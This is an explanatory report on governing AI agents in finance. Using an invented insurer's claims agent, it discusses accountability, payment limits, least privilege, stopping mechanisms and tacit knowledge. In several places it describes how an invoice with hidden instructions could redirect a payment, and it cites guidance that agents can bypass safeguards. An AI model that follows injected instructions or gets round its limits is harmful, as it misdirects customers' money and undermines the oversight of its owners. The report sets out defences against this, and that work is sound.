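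No firm told Mills that the accountability model should change, although many were considering how to comply with it as they automated more work. Mills agrees that the regime still applies, and leaves firms and regulators to work out how it should operate as AI becomes more autonomous. Some lawyers, however, want the regulator to close gaps that could leave managers liable for failings in AI, according to *FCA Urged To Clarify AI Rules For Senior Managers* (Davidson, 2026). TheCityUK, an industry body, asked for clarity about complex supply chains that include unregulated technology companies. It isn't obvious what steps are reasonable when a manager cannot inspect the vendor's model.

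A case that did not involve AI gives part of the answer. In 2018 the bank TSB moved its customers to a new computer platform, and many of them could not use their accounts properly. The regulators fined the bank £48.65 million. In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks and insurers, also fined TSB's former chief information officer £81,620. It found that the officer had not taken reasonable steps to make sure the bank managed its main technology supplier adequately. A senior manager at the invented insurer could expect similar questions about how much the firm had relied on its vendor's assurances.

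### What the FCA saw in firms

On 19 October 2026 the FCA published *AI in financial services*, which gives examples of how firms were governing AI. It draws on the FCA's supervisory work, its contacts with industry and its AI Lab, where firms try out new systems. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer report that the publication contains 20 short case studies, and trace the work to a recommendation by the House of Commons Treasury Committee. The examples create no new requirements, and the FCA intends to update them as the technology develops.

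The FCA's examples of good practice include clear routes for raising problems, people trained to oversee AI, and a stated level of risk that guides where the firm uses AI. The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* (2026) reports that one firm set up an independent ethics panel to review proposed uses before deployment. According to Mondaq, the FCA also wants compliance, risk and audit staff to have enough expertise to challenge the use of AI and the authority to intervene.

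Among the poor examples, some firms had deployed AI tools before deciding how to govern them. When risks emerged, these firms had no clear route for raising issues or challenging decisions, and adding governance afterwards left gaps in accountability, according to the National Law Review. Other firms had no formal process for testing, challenging and approving uses of AI, which left gaps in their records.

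Suppose the invented insurer had appointed the claims manager as the agent's owner six months after switching it on. By then, the programmer who shortened the handbook had left, and the adjusters who used to handle refusals had moved to other departments. Nobody had written down why 300 old claims seemed a large enough test. The new owner could answer for what the agent did from that day on, but could only guess why it worked as it did.

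The FCA chose its cases as illustrations, so they do not show how common late governance is or how many customers it has harmed. Lewis Silkin report that 94 per cent of respondents to the broader 2026 survey had firm-wide AI policies, principles or standards, but that monitoring and periodic review after deployment were much less common than checks beforehand. According to Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026), the detailed findings come from 105 full responses and describe the participating firms, not the whole sector. Even so, the results suggest that appointing an owner at launch is not enough, because attention starts to fade then.

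### Whether personal accountability works

The main argument for making one person accountable for each agent is about incentives. If the claims agent saves the insurer money, the manager who introduced it will probably get some of the credit. If nobody is accountable for it, wrong refusals harm customers and shareholders, but the people who could have prevented them lose nothing.

But someone who could lose their job over an agent's mistakes may refuse to take one on, even if it would get customers their money sooner. Some evidence of such caution comes from discussions the Bank of England held with banks and insurers in late 2025. Its *Summary of AI roundtables* (2026) records that risk staff's caution may delay the use of AI. Participants disagreed about whether this caution was excessive. They attributed it partly to a shortage of expertise and partly to a wish to be able to show regulators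 that the firm had complied. However, the discussions concerned risk staff more than owners, and firms have an interest in complaining about delays.

Personal liability has not kept agents out of UK finance, where 80 per cent of the full respondents to the 2026 survey had deployed them, but it may have helped to keep them under close control. Only 2 per cent reported agents with broad autonomy. Lewis Silkin reports that fewer than 10 per cent expected agents to perform tasks such as approving customer outcomes or initiating payments, even counting planned uses. It is unclear from these figures how much of this restraint comes from managers' fear for themselves and how much from good judgement about what agents can do.

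Making the business manager the owner also makes defensive refusals less likely, because that manager answers for delay as well. Directors ask a claims manager, for example, about both wrong refusals and waiting times, so the manager benefits when a customer receives £340 in an hour instead of three weeks, whereas a risk officer gains nothing from the faster payment.

A more troubling possibility is that the owner becomes a scapegoat, or what Elish calls a moral crumple zone. The directors might turn down the claims manager's request for more adjusters and then blame the manager when nobody reads the refusals. The reasonable-steps test offers some protection because it considers what the person could have done. If the manager asked in writing for a larger test and the operations director said no, the director has to explain that decision. In the TSB case the bank paid a fine almost 600 times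 as large as the executive's, so the penalty on one person did not replace the penalty on the organisation. An internal inquiry has no reasonable-steps test unless the insurer adopts one, and a frightened board may prefer to dismiss the owner quickly.

Ownership can also exist only on paper. Having an accountable person, as 84 per cent of firms did in 2024, does not show that this person could explain or stop anything. An auditor could check fairly quickly by choosing one of last week's refusals and asking the owner to explain it from the file. The auditor could also ask when the owner last stopped any part of the agent's work, and how many other agents they own. An owner who has never read a refusal and answers for 30 agents is an owner in name only. If the insurer cannot give the claims manager the time and staff to do better, it should hand refusals back from the agent to the adjusters.

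## Setting limits on what an agent may do

Before the claims manager can answer for the invented insurer's claims agent, the insurer has to decide what the agent may do on its behalf. This is the agent's delegated authority. It differs from technical access, which is what the software lets the agent do, and from capability, which is what the agent can do well. The claims agent has authority to pay up to £500 on a claim, but a setting left over from testing might let it pay £10,000. It might also be able to assess a £4,000 roof claim as well as most adjusters.

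Problems arise when an agent's access, authority and capability do not match. If its access is wider than its authority, only its written instructions keep it from paying £10,000, and those could fail if the agent misreads something or an invoice contains a hidden message. If its authority is wider than its capability, it will make mistakes in work it is permitted to do. In the ceiling claim, for example, the insurer let the agent refuse claims for gradual wear, which it could not reliably recognise. Capability beyond the agent's authority does little harm, since the roof claim waits for an adjuster. The insurer may be tempted to raise the limit, but a good record on £400 kitchen floors is weak evidence that the agent can handle roofs.

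The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) also separates the range of actions an agent may take from its autonomy, meaning how far it decides for itself how to reach a goal. An agent that must follow a fixed procedure has less autonomy than one that may use its own judgement, even if both can pay £500. The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a Singapore government agency, published the framework in January 2026 as guidance for organisations that deploy agents, and revised it in May after comments from more than 60 companies. Under its four parts, organisations should assess the risks and limit them in advance, make people meaningfully accountable, use technical controls throughout an agent's life, and give the agent's users the information and training to use it responsibly.

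### The principal-agent problem

Anyone who delegates work takes on a risk that economists call the principal-agent problem. The agent, who does the work, may want something different from the principal, who assigns it, and usually knows more about how the work is being done. An adjuster whose bonus depends on closing files might overpay to avoid arguments, and a claims manager who cannot reread every file may never find out. Firms respond by checking the work, linking pay to the results they want, and limiting what an employee can do alone.

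Jonathan Hall, then a member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which looks for risks to the whole financial system, applied this idea to AI in a speech published on 11 November 2026. According to Legal 500's summary, Hall described a "new age of delegation" but used three case studies to show that both delegation and the risk of "principal-agent misalignment" are old. He stressed governance, transparency and accountability, and did not call for new regulations. Sarah Breeden, the Bank's deputy governor, had been less confident in June, when she said its frameworks "were not built to contemplate autonomous agents" (Seers, 2026).

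The comparison with employees explains the cause of the problem well. If the software team tells the claims agent to settle as many claims as possible without an adjuster, the agent may pay a doubtful claim that it should have referred, even though it does not want a bonus. The comparison is less useful for finding remedies, because pay has no influence on the agent and the organisation has to rely more on limits.

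The chain is also longer, running from the directors through the claims manager and the software team to the vendor's model. The principal's wishes can get lost at any link, as the sentence about weeks was before the agent had read any claims.

### Identity and least privilege

The payment system can apply a limit to the claims agent only if it can identify the agent. IMDA recommends that each agent have a unique identity that other systems can verify cryptographically, tied to a human user, a department or a supervising agent. The records should also show whether the agent acted on its own authority, as when the claims agent pays for a kitchen floor, or on someone's behalf, as when it looks up a policy for an adjuster. In the second case, it should see only what the adjuster may see.

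IMDA notes that most existing login systems are designed for a single individual with fixed permissions, and work poorly when an agent serves several people with different permissions or starts other agents. It suggests issuing all identities from one central system, so that an organisation can find and remove those it no longer needs.

Least privilege means giving an agent only the tools and data its task requires. The claims agent needs to read only the policy of the customer whose claim it is handling, and to send money only to the bank account already on that policy. It therefore has no tool for changing the account number. If an invoice contained hidden instructions to redirect the payment, the agent could not follow them, however persuasive they were.

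As a rule of thumb, IMDA has advised since January that people should not be able to give an agent greater permissions than they have themselves. That is sensible for access to files but too weak for payments, because it limits the size of each action and not the number of actions. An adjuster who may settle claims of up to £5,000 and closes 20 a day can pay out at most £100,000 a day. The claims agent has a limit of £500 per claim, but it can settle enough claims to pay out £1 million a day.

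### Payment limits

Suppose an insurer lets an agent pay up to £500 a claim, and the agent handles 2,000 claims a day. The agent can then pay out £1 million a day, even though the people who agreed on the £500 limit may never have chosen that total or even noticed it.

On an ordinary day the agent might pay 1,400 claims at an average of £250, or £350,000 in all. Suppose a faulty price list makes it pay £500 on each. The total doubles to £700,000, but every payment is within the limit for a single payment, so the payment system rejects nothing. A daily limit of £450,000 would stop the agent after 900 payments. An hourly limit of £50,000 would stop it after 100, when it would have overpaid by about £25,000.

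Low daily totals can also delay valid claims. After a storm, the number of valid claims might triple, and the agent would reach its total by lunchtime, leaving customers with water-damaged homes waiting for their money. Somebody therefore has to be available to review the claims and raise the total for the day.

Totals for the whole insurer do not reveal a large claim that has been split into smaller ones. Suppose the agent may pay up to £500 on a claim, and a customer is owed £1,500 after a pipe bursts. The builder sends separate bills for plaster, flooring and paint, and the agent pays £500 on each, so no adjuster looks at the damage. The customer and the builder may be honest, but a dishonest customer could split a claim this way on purpose.

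The agent register limits the agent to £500 a claim, but in this case the payment system applied the limit to each payment. If the system adds up all the payments on a claim, it will refuse the second bill. The customer could still open three claims, one for each bill, so the system also needs a total for each customer. To catch a fraudulent builder who collects £500 from each of 40 customers, it would also need a total for each bank account.

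The insurer might choose these limits:

| Limit | Setting | Problem it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Each claim, all payments together | £500 | Several bills for one large repair |
| Each customer over 12 months | £1,000 | One loss divided into several claims |
| Each bank account over a month | £2,000 | One builder collecting from many customers |
| All payments in an hour | £50,000 | A fault that repeats quickly |
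| All payments in a day | £450,000 | A slower fault, or many small ones |
| Refusals in a day | 350 | A misread exclusion |

Limits on payments protect the insurer's money, but they don't protect customers from wrong refusals, which cost the insurer nothing on the day. The last row addresses this. If the agent usually refuses 300 claims a day and suddenly refuses 500, the system would send 150 of them to adjusters. It would not have caught the 60 claims a day in the earlier example if the agent had misread the same exclusion from the start, because they would already be part of the usual 300.

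Bank of England staff have suggested similar controls for the whole financial system. Bank Underground's *Could financial infrastructure be used to govern AI agents?* (2025) proposes capping the number or value of payments from digital wallets that agents control, registering those wallets, and flagging unusual transactions.

### Separation, expiry and stopping

Insurers already divide the work of making a payment between two employees, and can divide it between two agents. One could assess claims and propose payments but not send money, and the other could send money but not alter claim files. IMDA suggests that agents exchange structured messages instead of free text, to reduce the risk that one passes unintended instructions to another. If the message has room only for a claim number and an amount, it cannot carry persuasive text from a fraudulent invoice to the second agent. Because similar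 models tend to share mistakes, an ordinary program that checks the amount against the totals may do the second agent's job better.

Extra agents can also multiply a limit by accident. If the claims agent starts ten helpers and each has its own daily limit of £450,000, together they can pay out £4.5 million a day. All the agents' payments should count towards one shared limit. IMDA's May version goes further and recommends that an agent's authority generally not be transferable, which would stop the claims agent from passing on its power to pay.

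The same version recommends that authority last only for a set time or a single session. One of IMDA's examples is a coding assistant made by the technology company Tencent, in which a user's permission to modify files ends with the session, though permission to run a command can be permanent. The claims agent's access to a customer's file could end when the claim closes. All its authority could end on 1 February 2027, the date of its next review, unless the owner renews it. A forgotten agent would then stop paying claims. The claims manager's deputy must also be able to renew the authority, so that an agent people depend on doesn't stop because the manager is on holiday that day.

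The means of stopping the agent should not depend on the agent. The model has to interpret a message telling it to stop like any other text, but if an engineer cancels the agent's keys, the payment system will reject whatever it sends. The engineer must also cancel the helpers' keys, and somebody has to deal with the unfinished claims, because the agent may have paid a customer without closing the file, and an adjuster who takes over could easily pay again. Bank Underground uses the term "reversible unhobbling" for giving AI systems tool access that people can later withdraw.

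### The limits some companies have chosen

A case study in IMDA's May version describes how Dayos, a company that automates office work, let an agent handle IT requests from its own staff. Dayos first scored each type of request on how much harm a mistake would do, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. The agent resolves about 60 per cent of requests, such as password resets, without an engineer. For another 30 per cent, such as failed connections between systems, it finds the likely cause but may act only with an engineer's approval. It does not handle the remaining 10 per cent, which include changes to security settings.

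Dayos treats every action in the first group as reversible, and the agent asks the user to confirm before it closes the request. This may be too optimistic, because an impostor who asks for a password reset will also confirm it. Dayos can reset the password again, but it cannot undo whatever the impostor read in the meantime.

Terminal 3, a data privacy company in Hong Kong, uses an agent to run its monthly payroll. Before each run, the human resources director issues a digital credential that sets out which employees' records the agent may use, the rates for compulsory contributions, the caps on expense claims and the most it may transfer in total, which is the sum of base salaries plus a margin. Secure hardware checks every action against the credential and blocks anything outside it. The agent works with reference codes and never receives the salaries or bank account numbers themselves.

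This is close to what the claims agent needs, because it limits the total as well as the individual items and lasts for only one month's payroll. Payroll is an easier case, though, because Terminal 3 knows before the month ends roughly how much it will pay, while the insurer cannot know how many pipes will burst.

The Singapore bank OCBC gave the agents at its private bank access to sensitive documents but no power to decide anything. They read tax returns, property documents and company reports, and draft a memo on where a client's wealth came from. They start only when a predefined workflow triggers them, and human reviewers make the final decision.

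The case studies are useful evidence that companies can set such limits and still get work out of their agents. They are weaker evidence that the companies chose the right limits, because they do not give error rates or report how often a limit blocked a harmful action. Dayos reports saving $121,000 a year on software licences, but does not report how many requests its agent got wrong.

Financial regulators are working on more specific arrangements. Digital Policy Alert's *Monetary Authority published white paper on safeguards for agentic finance at runtime* (2026) records a 3 July proposal for a framework developed by industry in Singapore. The Edge Singapore reports that firms have applied the framework to agents that make routine payments within predefined mandates. In the UK, the FCA plans to work with industry, other regulators and AI companies to develop a framework for agentic finance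 that will cover agents' identity and delegated authority.

### Who controls the limits

A programmer at the invented insurer may have no authority to approve even a £50 payment, yet might be able to raise the agent's limit from £500 to £5,000 by adding a zero to a settings file. That change would affect every payment the agent makes.

In *The Authority Resolution Framework*, Shariff (2026), an independent researcher, argues that agents move power to whoever controls their objectives and permissions, rather than removing it from the organisation. Shariff therefore recommends that organisations record, measure and audit that control as they would any other authority. The argument draws on the sociologist Max Weber, who distinguished the formal right to give an order from the likelihood that people will obey it.

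Staff's written authority often differs from the authority they use in practice. The insurer's rules might let an adjuster settle claims of up to £5,000 alone, while every adjuster telephones a senior colleague about anything over £2,000. An agent given the written limit would have more freedom than any adjuster had ever used. Shariff proposes a score for this difference, based on comparing decisions with the rules, mapping who influences whom, and questioning staff systematically. A further method would audit who controls an agent's design. The score would count only after business, technical and governance staff had each confirmed it independently, because each group can find faults that the others would miss.

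Shariff acknowledges not having tested the method yet, but the insurer can borrow the idea of independent confirmation without the score. The claims manager could request a higher limit, the software team could enter it, and risk staff could check that the new setting matches the request and that somebody has worked out the new daily maximum. None of them could raise the limit alone, and the agent should have no access to the settings file.

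Requiring three people to change a limit can delay the response when something goes wrong at night. The insurer can avoid this by letting the engineer on duty lower a limit or suspend payments immediately, and requiring the others only for an increase. Independent checks can also become a formality if risk staff confirm every request in seconds, so an auditor should look at whether they have ever refused one.

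### Software rules and written policy

The insurer can put its £500 limit in a policy document, in the agent's instructions or in the payment system. A policy document has no effect on the agent unless somebody gives it to the agent. An instruction usually works, but the model may misapply it, and IMDA warns that agents can bypass or "forget" such safeguards. A payment system that rejects anything over £500 enforces the limit whatever the model does. IMDA therefore prefers fixed rules in software, especially for higher-risk actions, and recommends more monitoring or human review where an organisation has to rely on weaker controls.

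Software can apply a rule only if it can tell from the available data whether the rule has been broken. It can compare £340 with £500, but it cannot tell from the amount whether the customer really had a kitchen floor, whether the quote was reasonable or whether the policy covers the damage. A payment for an invented leak passes every limit in the table if it is small enough and goes to a new customer. Fixed rules can also enforce a mistake. If Terminal 3's director entered the wrong contribution rate, the hardware would hold the agent to it for every employee.

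Fixed rules also apply when there is a good reason for an exception. Suppose a family's boiler fails in January and the repair comes to £510 after the customer's share. An adjuster with a £500 limit might phone the claims manager and have an answer in two minutes. The payment system will reject the payment however urgent the repair is. Somebody has to decide in advance where such cases go and how quickly a person will look at them.

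For some questions, a second model may be a better check than a fixed rule. IMDA gives the example of harmful content, which takes too many forms for a programmer to list. The insurer could use a second model to check invoices for signs of hidden instructions. The model will sometimes be wrong, so the insurer should also keep its limits on payments.

When software cannot make a judgement, the insurer can sometimes have it apply a cruder rule instead. The register allows the agent to refuse a claim only if the policy "plainly" excludes the damage, which no payment system can test. But the claims system can block the agent from refusing any claim for a leak, leaving those decisions to adjusters. If 40 of the agent's 300 daily refusals involve leaks, reviewing them would take two adjusters a full day, and they would probably refuse most of the 40 anyway. Under this rule, the customer with the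 ruined ceiling would have been paid. The adjusters would still have to decide which leaks count as gradual wear, and the handbook's sentence about weeks covers only part of what they look for.

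## Why skilled workers know more than their procedures say

Tacit knowledge is knowledge that people use but have not stated or cannot fully state. An experienced adjuster at the invented insurer can often tell from a photograph whether a pipe leaked for one night or for months. If a new colleague asks how, the adjuster may point to the brown rings on the ceiling, then remember a recent leak that left rings just like them. Both can learn what matters from the handbook's sentence about weeks, but not how to recognise it.

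### Knowing how and knowing that

The term "tacit knowledge" comes from Michael Polanyi, a chemist who turned to philosophy. *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) starts from the fact that "we can know more than we can tell". One of Polanyi's examples was a familiar face, which people recognise at once, but any description they give would fit millions of others.

In *Tacit Knowing* (1962), Polanyi explained that people attend to a whole by relying on details they are not attending to. A cyclist stays upright by making many small movements, and may have a completely wrong idea of what they are. Medical students cannot use a textbook's lists of symptoms until they have practised on patients. Switching attention to the details can spoil the performance, much as the word "table" loses its meaning if someone says it twenty times and listens to the sound. An adjuster who has to score every stain separately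 might therefore judge worse, at least at first, than one who looks at the whole ceiling. But Polanyi thought such analysis could deepen people's understanding if they put the details back together afterwards.

Gilbert Ryle (1946), in *Knowing How and Knowing That*, distinguished knowing that something is true from knowing how to do something. Ryle imagined a good chess player who teaches a bad one every rule and tactical tip. The bad player memorises them all and still plays badly, because a player also has to see which tip fits the position and how to apply it. More tips would not help, since the player would have to apply those too. The same problem arises if the insurer tells its staff that several brown rings on a ceiling mean a long leak. Somebody still has to decide whether a faint mark is a ring, and whether rings on that particular ceiling are misleading.

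Ryle wrote that it is always possible in principle to explain why a skilled person tends to succeed. But reading the explanation does not make anyone skilled. A reviewer who has never assessed a claim could therefore make mistakes even with a perfect handbook.

Some philosophers deny that knowing how is a separate kind of knowledge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How* describes Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson's view that knowing how to swim means knowing, of some way of swimming, that it is a way to swim. They answer Ryle's regress by arguing that people can use a fact without first deciding to think about it, as drivers do when they brake at a red light. A harder objection is that a beginner can know the relevant fact and still be unable to swim, for example after an instructor points at a swimmer and truthfully says, "You could swim like that." Defenders reply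 that a swimmer knows the same fact in a special, practical way. Critics find this obscure and suspect that this practical way of knowing is just knowing how under another name.

This dispute matters less to the insurer than one might expect, since neither side thinks that reading a true sentence about swimming is enough to enable someone to swim. But Carlotta Pavese, who argues that knowing how is knowledge of facts, offers an idea that is useful to anyone who writes procedures. She compares practical knowledge to a computer program, which breaks a task into steps that the system can already carry out. On this view, the detail a procedure needs depends on what its reader can already do. "Check whether the damage is gradual" is a single step for an adjuster, but a new clerk would need it broken into much smaller steps.

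### The laser builders

The sociologist Harry Collins studied a case in which written instructions should have had a good chance of working. Early in 1970 a Canadian defence laboratory announced the TEA laser, a gas laser that ran at atmospheric pressure, and other laboratories set out to build their own. The equipment was not especially expensive, and anyone who had built the simpler version could build another in a few days. Success was also easy to recognise, because the laser either worked or did not. For *The TEA Set* (Collins, 1974), he interviewed scientists in the laboratories about whom they had talked to and what they had learned.

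In the 1985 book *Changing Order*, Collins reported that no scientist had built a working laser from written sources alone. Everyone who succeeded had learned something essential through personal contact, and talking to a middleman who had never built one did not help. In *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire*, Collins (2001) reports that Western scientists first repeated certain Russian measurements of sapphire in 1999, about 20 years after the originals, and attributes at least part of the delay to missing tacit knowledge.

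After separating tacit knowledge into three kinds, which *Analysing Tacit Knowledge* summarises, Collins came to think that someone could have written this knowledge down.

Relational tacit knowledge is knowledge that people could state but have not. They may be keeping a secret, or they may not realise what the other person needs to hear. For example, an adjuster who told the programmer that the sentence about weeks did not matter might not have realised that the agent would not have the rule.

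Somatic tacit knowledge is held in the body. A plasterer can feel through the trowel when a wall is ready to smooth, and an adjuster can press a floorboard and feel that it has begun to rot. Collins believes that people could in principle state this kind of knowledge as well, for instance after measuring what the body responds to. The claims agent never touches a floor, so it depends on reports from plumbers and builders, who write down only a little of what they felt.

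Collective tacit knowledge comes from living among other people and sharing their judgements. In Collins's example, a machine can do much of a master baker's work, but it cannot judge how far a loaf may differ from the ideal and still be acceptable, because that depends on what people expect of bread. At the insurer, an adjuster needs similar knowledge to decide whether a customer should have to accept a new floor tile that almost matches the old ones. Collins does not expect anyone to put this kind of knowledge into words in the foreseeable future.

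The three kinds usually occur together and look the same to a newcomer, who has to learn each by spending time with somebody who knows it. Collins later judged that a lot of what the laser builders had been missing was relational. The study is therefore good evidence that written accounts leave out essential knowledge, but weaker evidence that this is unavoidable. An organisation with a poor handbook should be able to fill some of the gaps easily once somebody notices them.

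### Work as written and work as done

Written procedures also differ from what competent staff do every day. Li and Zhao (2026), in *Why Organizational Rules Fail AI*, draw on workplace research, including the anthropologist Julian Orr's study of photocopier technicians. Orr found that expert technicians improvised when diagnosing problems and told each other detailed "war stories" about difficult machines. The stories preserved cases that the official documentation did not cover. A manager who had read only the documentation might have thought the storytelling was a waste of time.

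Li and Zhao argue that procedures normally record what to do but not the times when doing it went wrong. Their example is a rule that staff should show an upset customer empathy before discussing a solution. Experienced staff remember a customer who only wanted to know the refund amount and got angrier with every expression of sympathy. An AI system that has only the rule will keep sympathising with such a customer.

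Employees sometimes use the gap between rules and practice to put pressure on their employer. In a work-to-rule, they keep working but do exactly what the rules require, which slows the work down. Suppose the insurer's handbook tells adjusters to telephone the builder about every repair quote, but in practice they call only when a price looks odd. At ten minutes a call, an adjuster with 20 claims a day who made every call would spend more than three hours on the telephone. The insurer could hardly discipline anyone for following its handbook. An AI agent given the same handbook might also query every quote, because nobody had written down which ones adjusters skip.

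However, work-to-rule protests are imperfect evidence that workers know more than their procedures say. People in a dispute tend to choose the most disruptive reading of a rule and stop doing favours, such as staying late, so not all of the delay comes from gaps in the rules. Workers also don't always have a good reason for skipping a required step. Adjusters may have stopped calling builders because it was tedious, and the insurer may have been paying inflated quotes ever since.

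### What this means for checking

The research on skill leads to an argument about checking an AI agent's work:

1. Skilled work relies partly on knowledge that workers have not stated.
2. A procedure contains only what somebody has stated.
3. A check against a procedure can find only departures from that procedure.

The check will therefore miss some errors that an expert would notice. In the ceiling claim, a reviewer with the shortened handbook would have agreed that the damage was gradual wear and confirmed the refusal. The check can also raise false alarms. If the agent had paid the claim because the photograph showed fresh damage, the reviewer might have recorded a breach of the exclusion.

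Procedures are still useful despite this conclusion. A reviewer doesn't need a feel for old pipes to see that the agent paid £510 when its limit was £500. A check misses more when a larger share of the work is like the ceiling rather than the payment limit. Each step of the argument also leaves the organisation some room to improve matters.

### Asking the experts

Workers can often state more than they have already. Polanyi described how the British police helped witnesses who could not describe a face by showing them slides of 550 facial features, such as eyes, lips and chins, and having them pick the closest matches. A good interviewer can do something similar by showing an adjuster photographs of 20 leaks, asking which ones look old, and then asking what would have to change in a picture to alter their answer. But Scenario Plus' *Classic Book Review* points out that the witnesses still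 could not explain how they matched a remembered nose to one on a slide. Polanyi also regarded the police picture as only one clue among others.

Companies have tried to build software from such questioning. *The Economics of Generative AI* (Brynjolfsson and Li, 2024) describes how programmers in the 1980s interviewed experts and turned their answers into hundreds or thousands of "if … then" rules. These expert systems helped to diagnose diseases and recommend loans, so the interviews captured something useful, but the systems had limited commercial success.

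Experts may also prefer not to answer. In *When My Skill Becomes Agent Skill*, Song, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave 61 professionals in sales, marketing, management and human resources a simulated task from their own field. A language model then extracted reusable knowledge from their work, their written reasoning and their conversations with simulated colleagues. The researchers asked some participants whether AI systems could reuse this knowledge, and others whether human professionals could. Participants were less willing to let AI systems use it, and worried about losing control of their expertise and being replaced. Because the knowledge came from a simulated task, they had less to lose than if it had come from their real jobs. The invented insurer has already moved most of its adjusters to other work, so those who remain have an obvious reason to keep their best methods to themselves.

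### Learning from examples

A procedure contains only what somebody has stated, but the model inside an AI agent has learned from examples, including many that involve skills nobody has put into rules. The best-known workplace evidence comes from *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025), which studied 5,172 customer-support workers at a large American company that sells business software. Most were in the Philippines and used chat to answer technical questions from small businesses in the United States.

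The company gave them an assistant built on GPT-3, an early large language model. A supplier had trained it further on past conversations, labelled with results such as whether the worker had solved the problem and how long it took. The training gave more weight to conversations by top performers. The assistant suggested replies and linked to technical documents, and the workers could edit or ignore its suggestions.

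Workers received the tool at different times, mostly in late 2020 and early 2021, because the budget was limited and only two people could train them. The economists could therefore compare the change in a worker's results after getting the tool with the results of colleagues who did not have it then. They allowed for the month, the worker's experience and lasting differences between workers. Managers chose who went first and might have favoured stronger staff, but a small pilot that assigned the tool at random gave similar results.

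Access to the assistant raised the number of problems workers solved per hour by 15 per cent on average, from a baseline of about two. The gain was 36 per cent among the least skilled fifth of workers. Workers with two months' experience and access to the tool did as well as workers without it who had more than six months' experience. The most skilled workers did not become significantly more productive, and they solved a slightly smaller share of their customers' problems.

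One would expect this pattern if the assistant passed on the habits of the best workers, who had little to gain from their own advice. One such habit, according to Brynjolfsson and colleagues, is asking more questions before offering a solution. Managers who wanted a weak worker to improve often only told them that their chats were taking too long.

The economists looked for more direct signs of this in the text of the chats. Among workers with the tool, the similarity between high-skilled and low-skilled workers' messages rose from 0.55 to 0.61, on a scale where 1 means identical in meaning. Less skilled workers changed how they wrote more than top performers did. Brynjolfsson and colleagues call this evidence "only suggestive" because customers' questions may also have changed.

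The assistant also broke down occasionally, and during these failures workers who had used it for some months still finished chats faster than before they had it. The improvement was concentrated among those who had followed its suggestions closely. They had apparently learned from it, though such failures were rare and the estimates are imprecise. In a later field experiment at the Chinese company Alibaba, *Generative AI in Action* (2026) found a similar effect within single conversations. Staff with an AI assistant replied faster and took a more active part, even late in a chat, when they were no longer using the assistant.

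The customer-support study is evidence that software can use knowledge people have not put into words, but it does not show that anyone can check the result. The supplier did not have to find out why the top performers did well, so the company had no new rules to compare the suggestions with. The study measured speed, problems solved and customer satisfaction, not whether each answer was correct or followed company policy. Workers also read every suggestion before a customer saw it, and on average followed only 38 per cent of them, whereas nobody reads the claims agent's output before it is used.

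Suppose the hypothetical insurer trained its agent on 50,000 leak claims that its best adjusters had decided. The agent might learn to tell an old stain from a new one. It might equally learn the adjusters' tendency to refuse claims with blurred photographs, which would be unfair to customers with cheap phones. The handbook mentions neither, so a reviewer couldn't use it to tell which one led to a particular refusal. Training on examples can therefore improve an agent's work without strengthening the check against the procedure.

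Examples are also scarce where experts are most valuable. The assistant in the study made no suggestions on topics where it had too little training data. An experienced adjuster may have seen only three leaks from underfloor heating and remember all of them.

### Checking without a rule

An organisation can also judge an agent's work by something other than a procedure, such as its results. The laboratories in Collins's study could tell whether their lasers worked without a theory of tacit knowledge. The insurer can count the refusals it has to reverse after a complaint, and an unexpected rise would reveal a mistake even if nobody could yet name the rule it broke.

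Results are less clear in insurance than in a laser laboratory. A customer who is paid too much rarely complains, and one whose claim the agent wrongly refuses may believe the refusal letter and give up. If the agent wrongly refuses three claims a day and one customer in three complains, the insurer hears about only one of the three mistakes, perhaps weeks later. Customers may also complain about correct decisions.

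The insurer can also ask adjusters to judge the agent's decisions directly, since they can say that a refusal looks wrong without stating a rule. To find out whether their opinion deserves any weight, the insurer could have two adjusters separately judge the same 100 leak refusals. If they agree on 90, they are probably applying a common standard, even if neither could write it down. If they agree on only 55, they are close to guessing, and the insurer should not blame the agent for failing to match them. Even high agreement would not prove that the adjusters are accurate, since both may have picked up the same prejudice from the colleague who trained them.

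Expert judgement is harder to use when somebody has to account for a decision. "It looked like an old leak" will not satisfy a customer with a ruined ceiling, and the software team will struggle to correct the agent if the claims manager can only say that its refusals look wrong. An adjuster who rejects a refusal should therefore at least try to give a reason. Some of these reasons will be relational knowledge, in Collins's sense, and the insurer can add them to the handbook.

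This kind of check also depends on people who still do the work. In the customer-support study, the most skilled workers followed the assistant's suggestions more and more often, even though the quality of their chats had slipped slightly. Brynjolfsson and colleagues worry that future versions of such a tool will have fewer original solutions to learn from. An insurer whose adjusters only confirm what the agent has decided may lose its expert judges in the same way. It could prevent this by having adjusters decide some ordinary leak claims without seeing the agent's answer.

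## Writing procedures that an agent's work can be checked against

A checkable procedure is a set of written instructions precise enough for a second party to tell whether someone followed them. "Refuse claims for gradual wear" is not checkable, because two reviewers can read the same plumber's report and disagree about whether the agent obeyed. "Refuse a leak claim only if the file contains a plumber's statement that the leak lasted more than two weeks" is checkable, because anyone can look for the statement in the file. Adjusters will never get everything they know into sentences like this, but Collins concluded that much of the knowledge the laser builders lacked could have been written down.

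To write such a procedure, somebody watches experts at work, asks them about hard cases, drafts rules, tests the draft on past cases, studies the cases where the draft and the experts disagree, and revises the rules. An organisation in a hurry can easily stop after drafting the rules, but then nobody knows whether they match what the experts do.

### Getting experts to describe their decisions

People tend to describe their work as it is supposed to go, so it helps to watch them first. An observer who spends a day beside an adjuster at the invented insurer might see them zoom in on the edge of every ceiling stain, a habit the adjuster has never mentioned. In a think-aloud session, the expert talks through a real or simulated problem while working on it. *Expert Mind* (Cervera, 2026) proposes such sessions for engineers in the energy industry nearing retirement, because thinking aloud brings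 out diagnostic steps that experts may not mention in an interview.

Cognitive task analysis is a family of methods for finding out what experts notice and how they decide. One of them, the critical decision method, starts from an unusual incident the expert handled. The interviewer goes back through the incident and asks what the expert noticed, what else it could have meant, and what they would have done if one detail had been different. According to Li and Zhao, such interviews can produce timelines, lists of cues and lists of what each decision required. Routine insurance claims are less useful because an adjuster who has settled thousands may not remember deciding anything.

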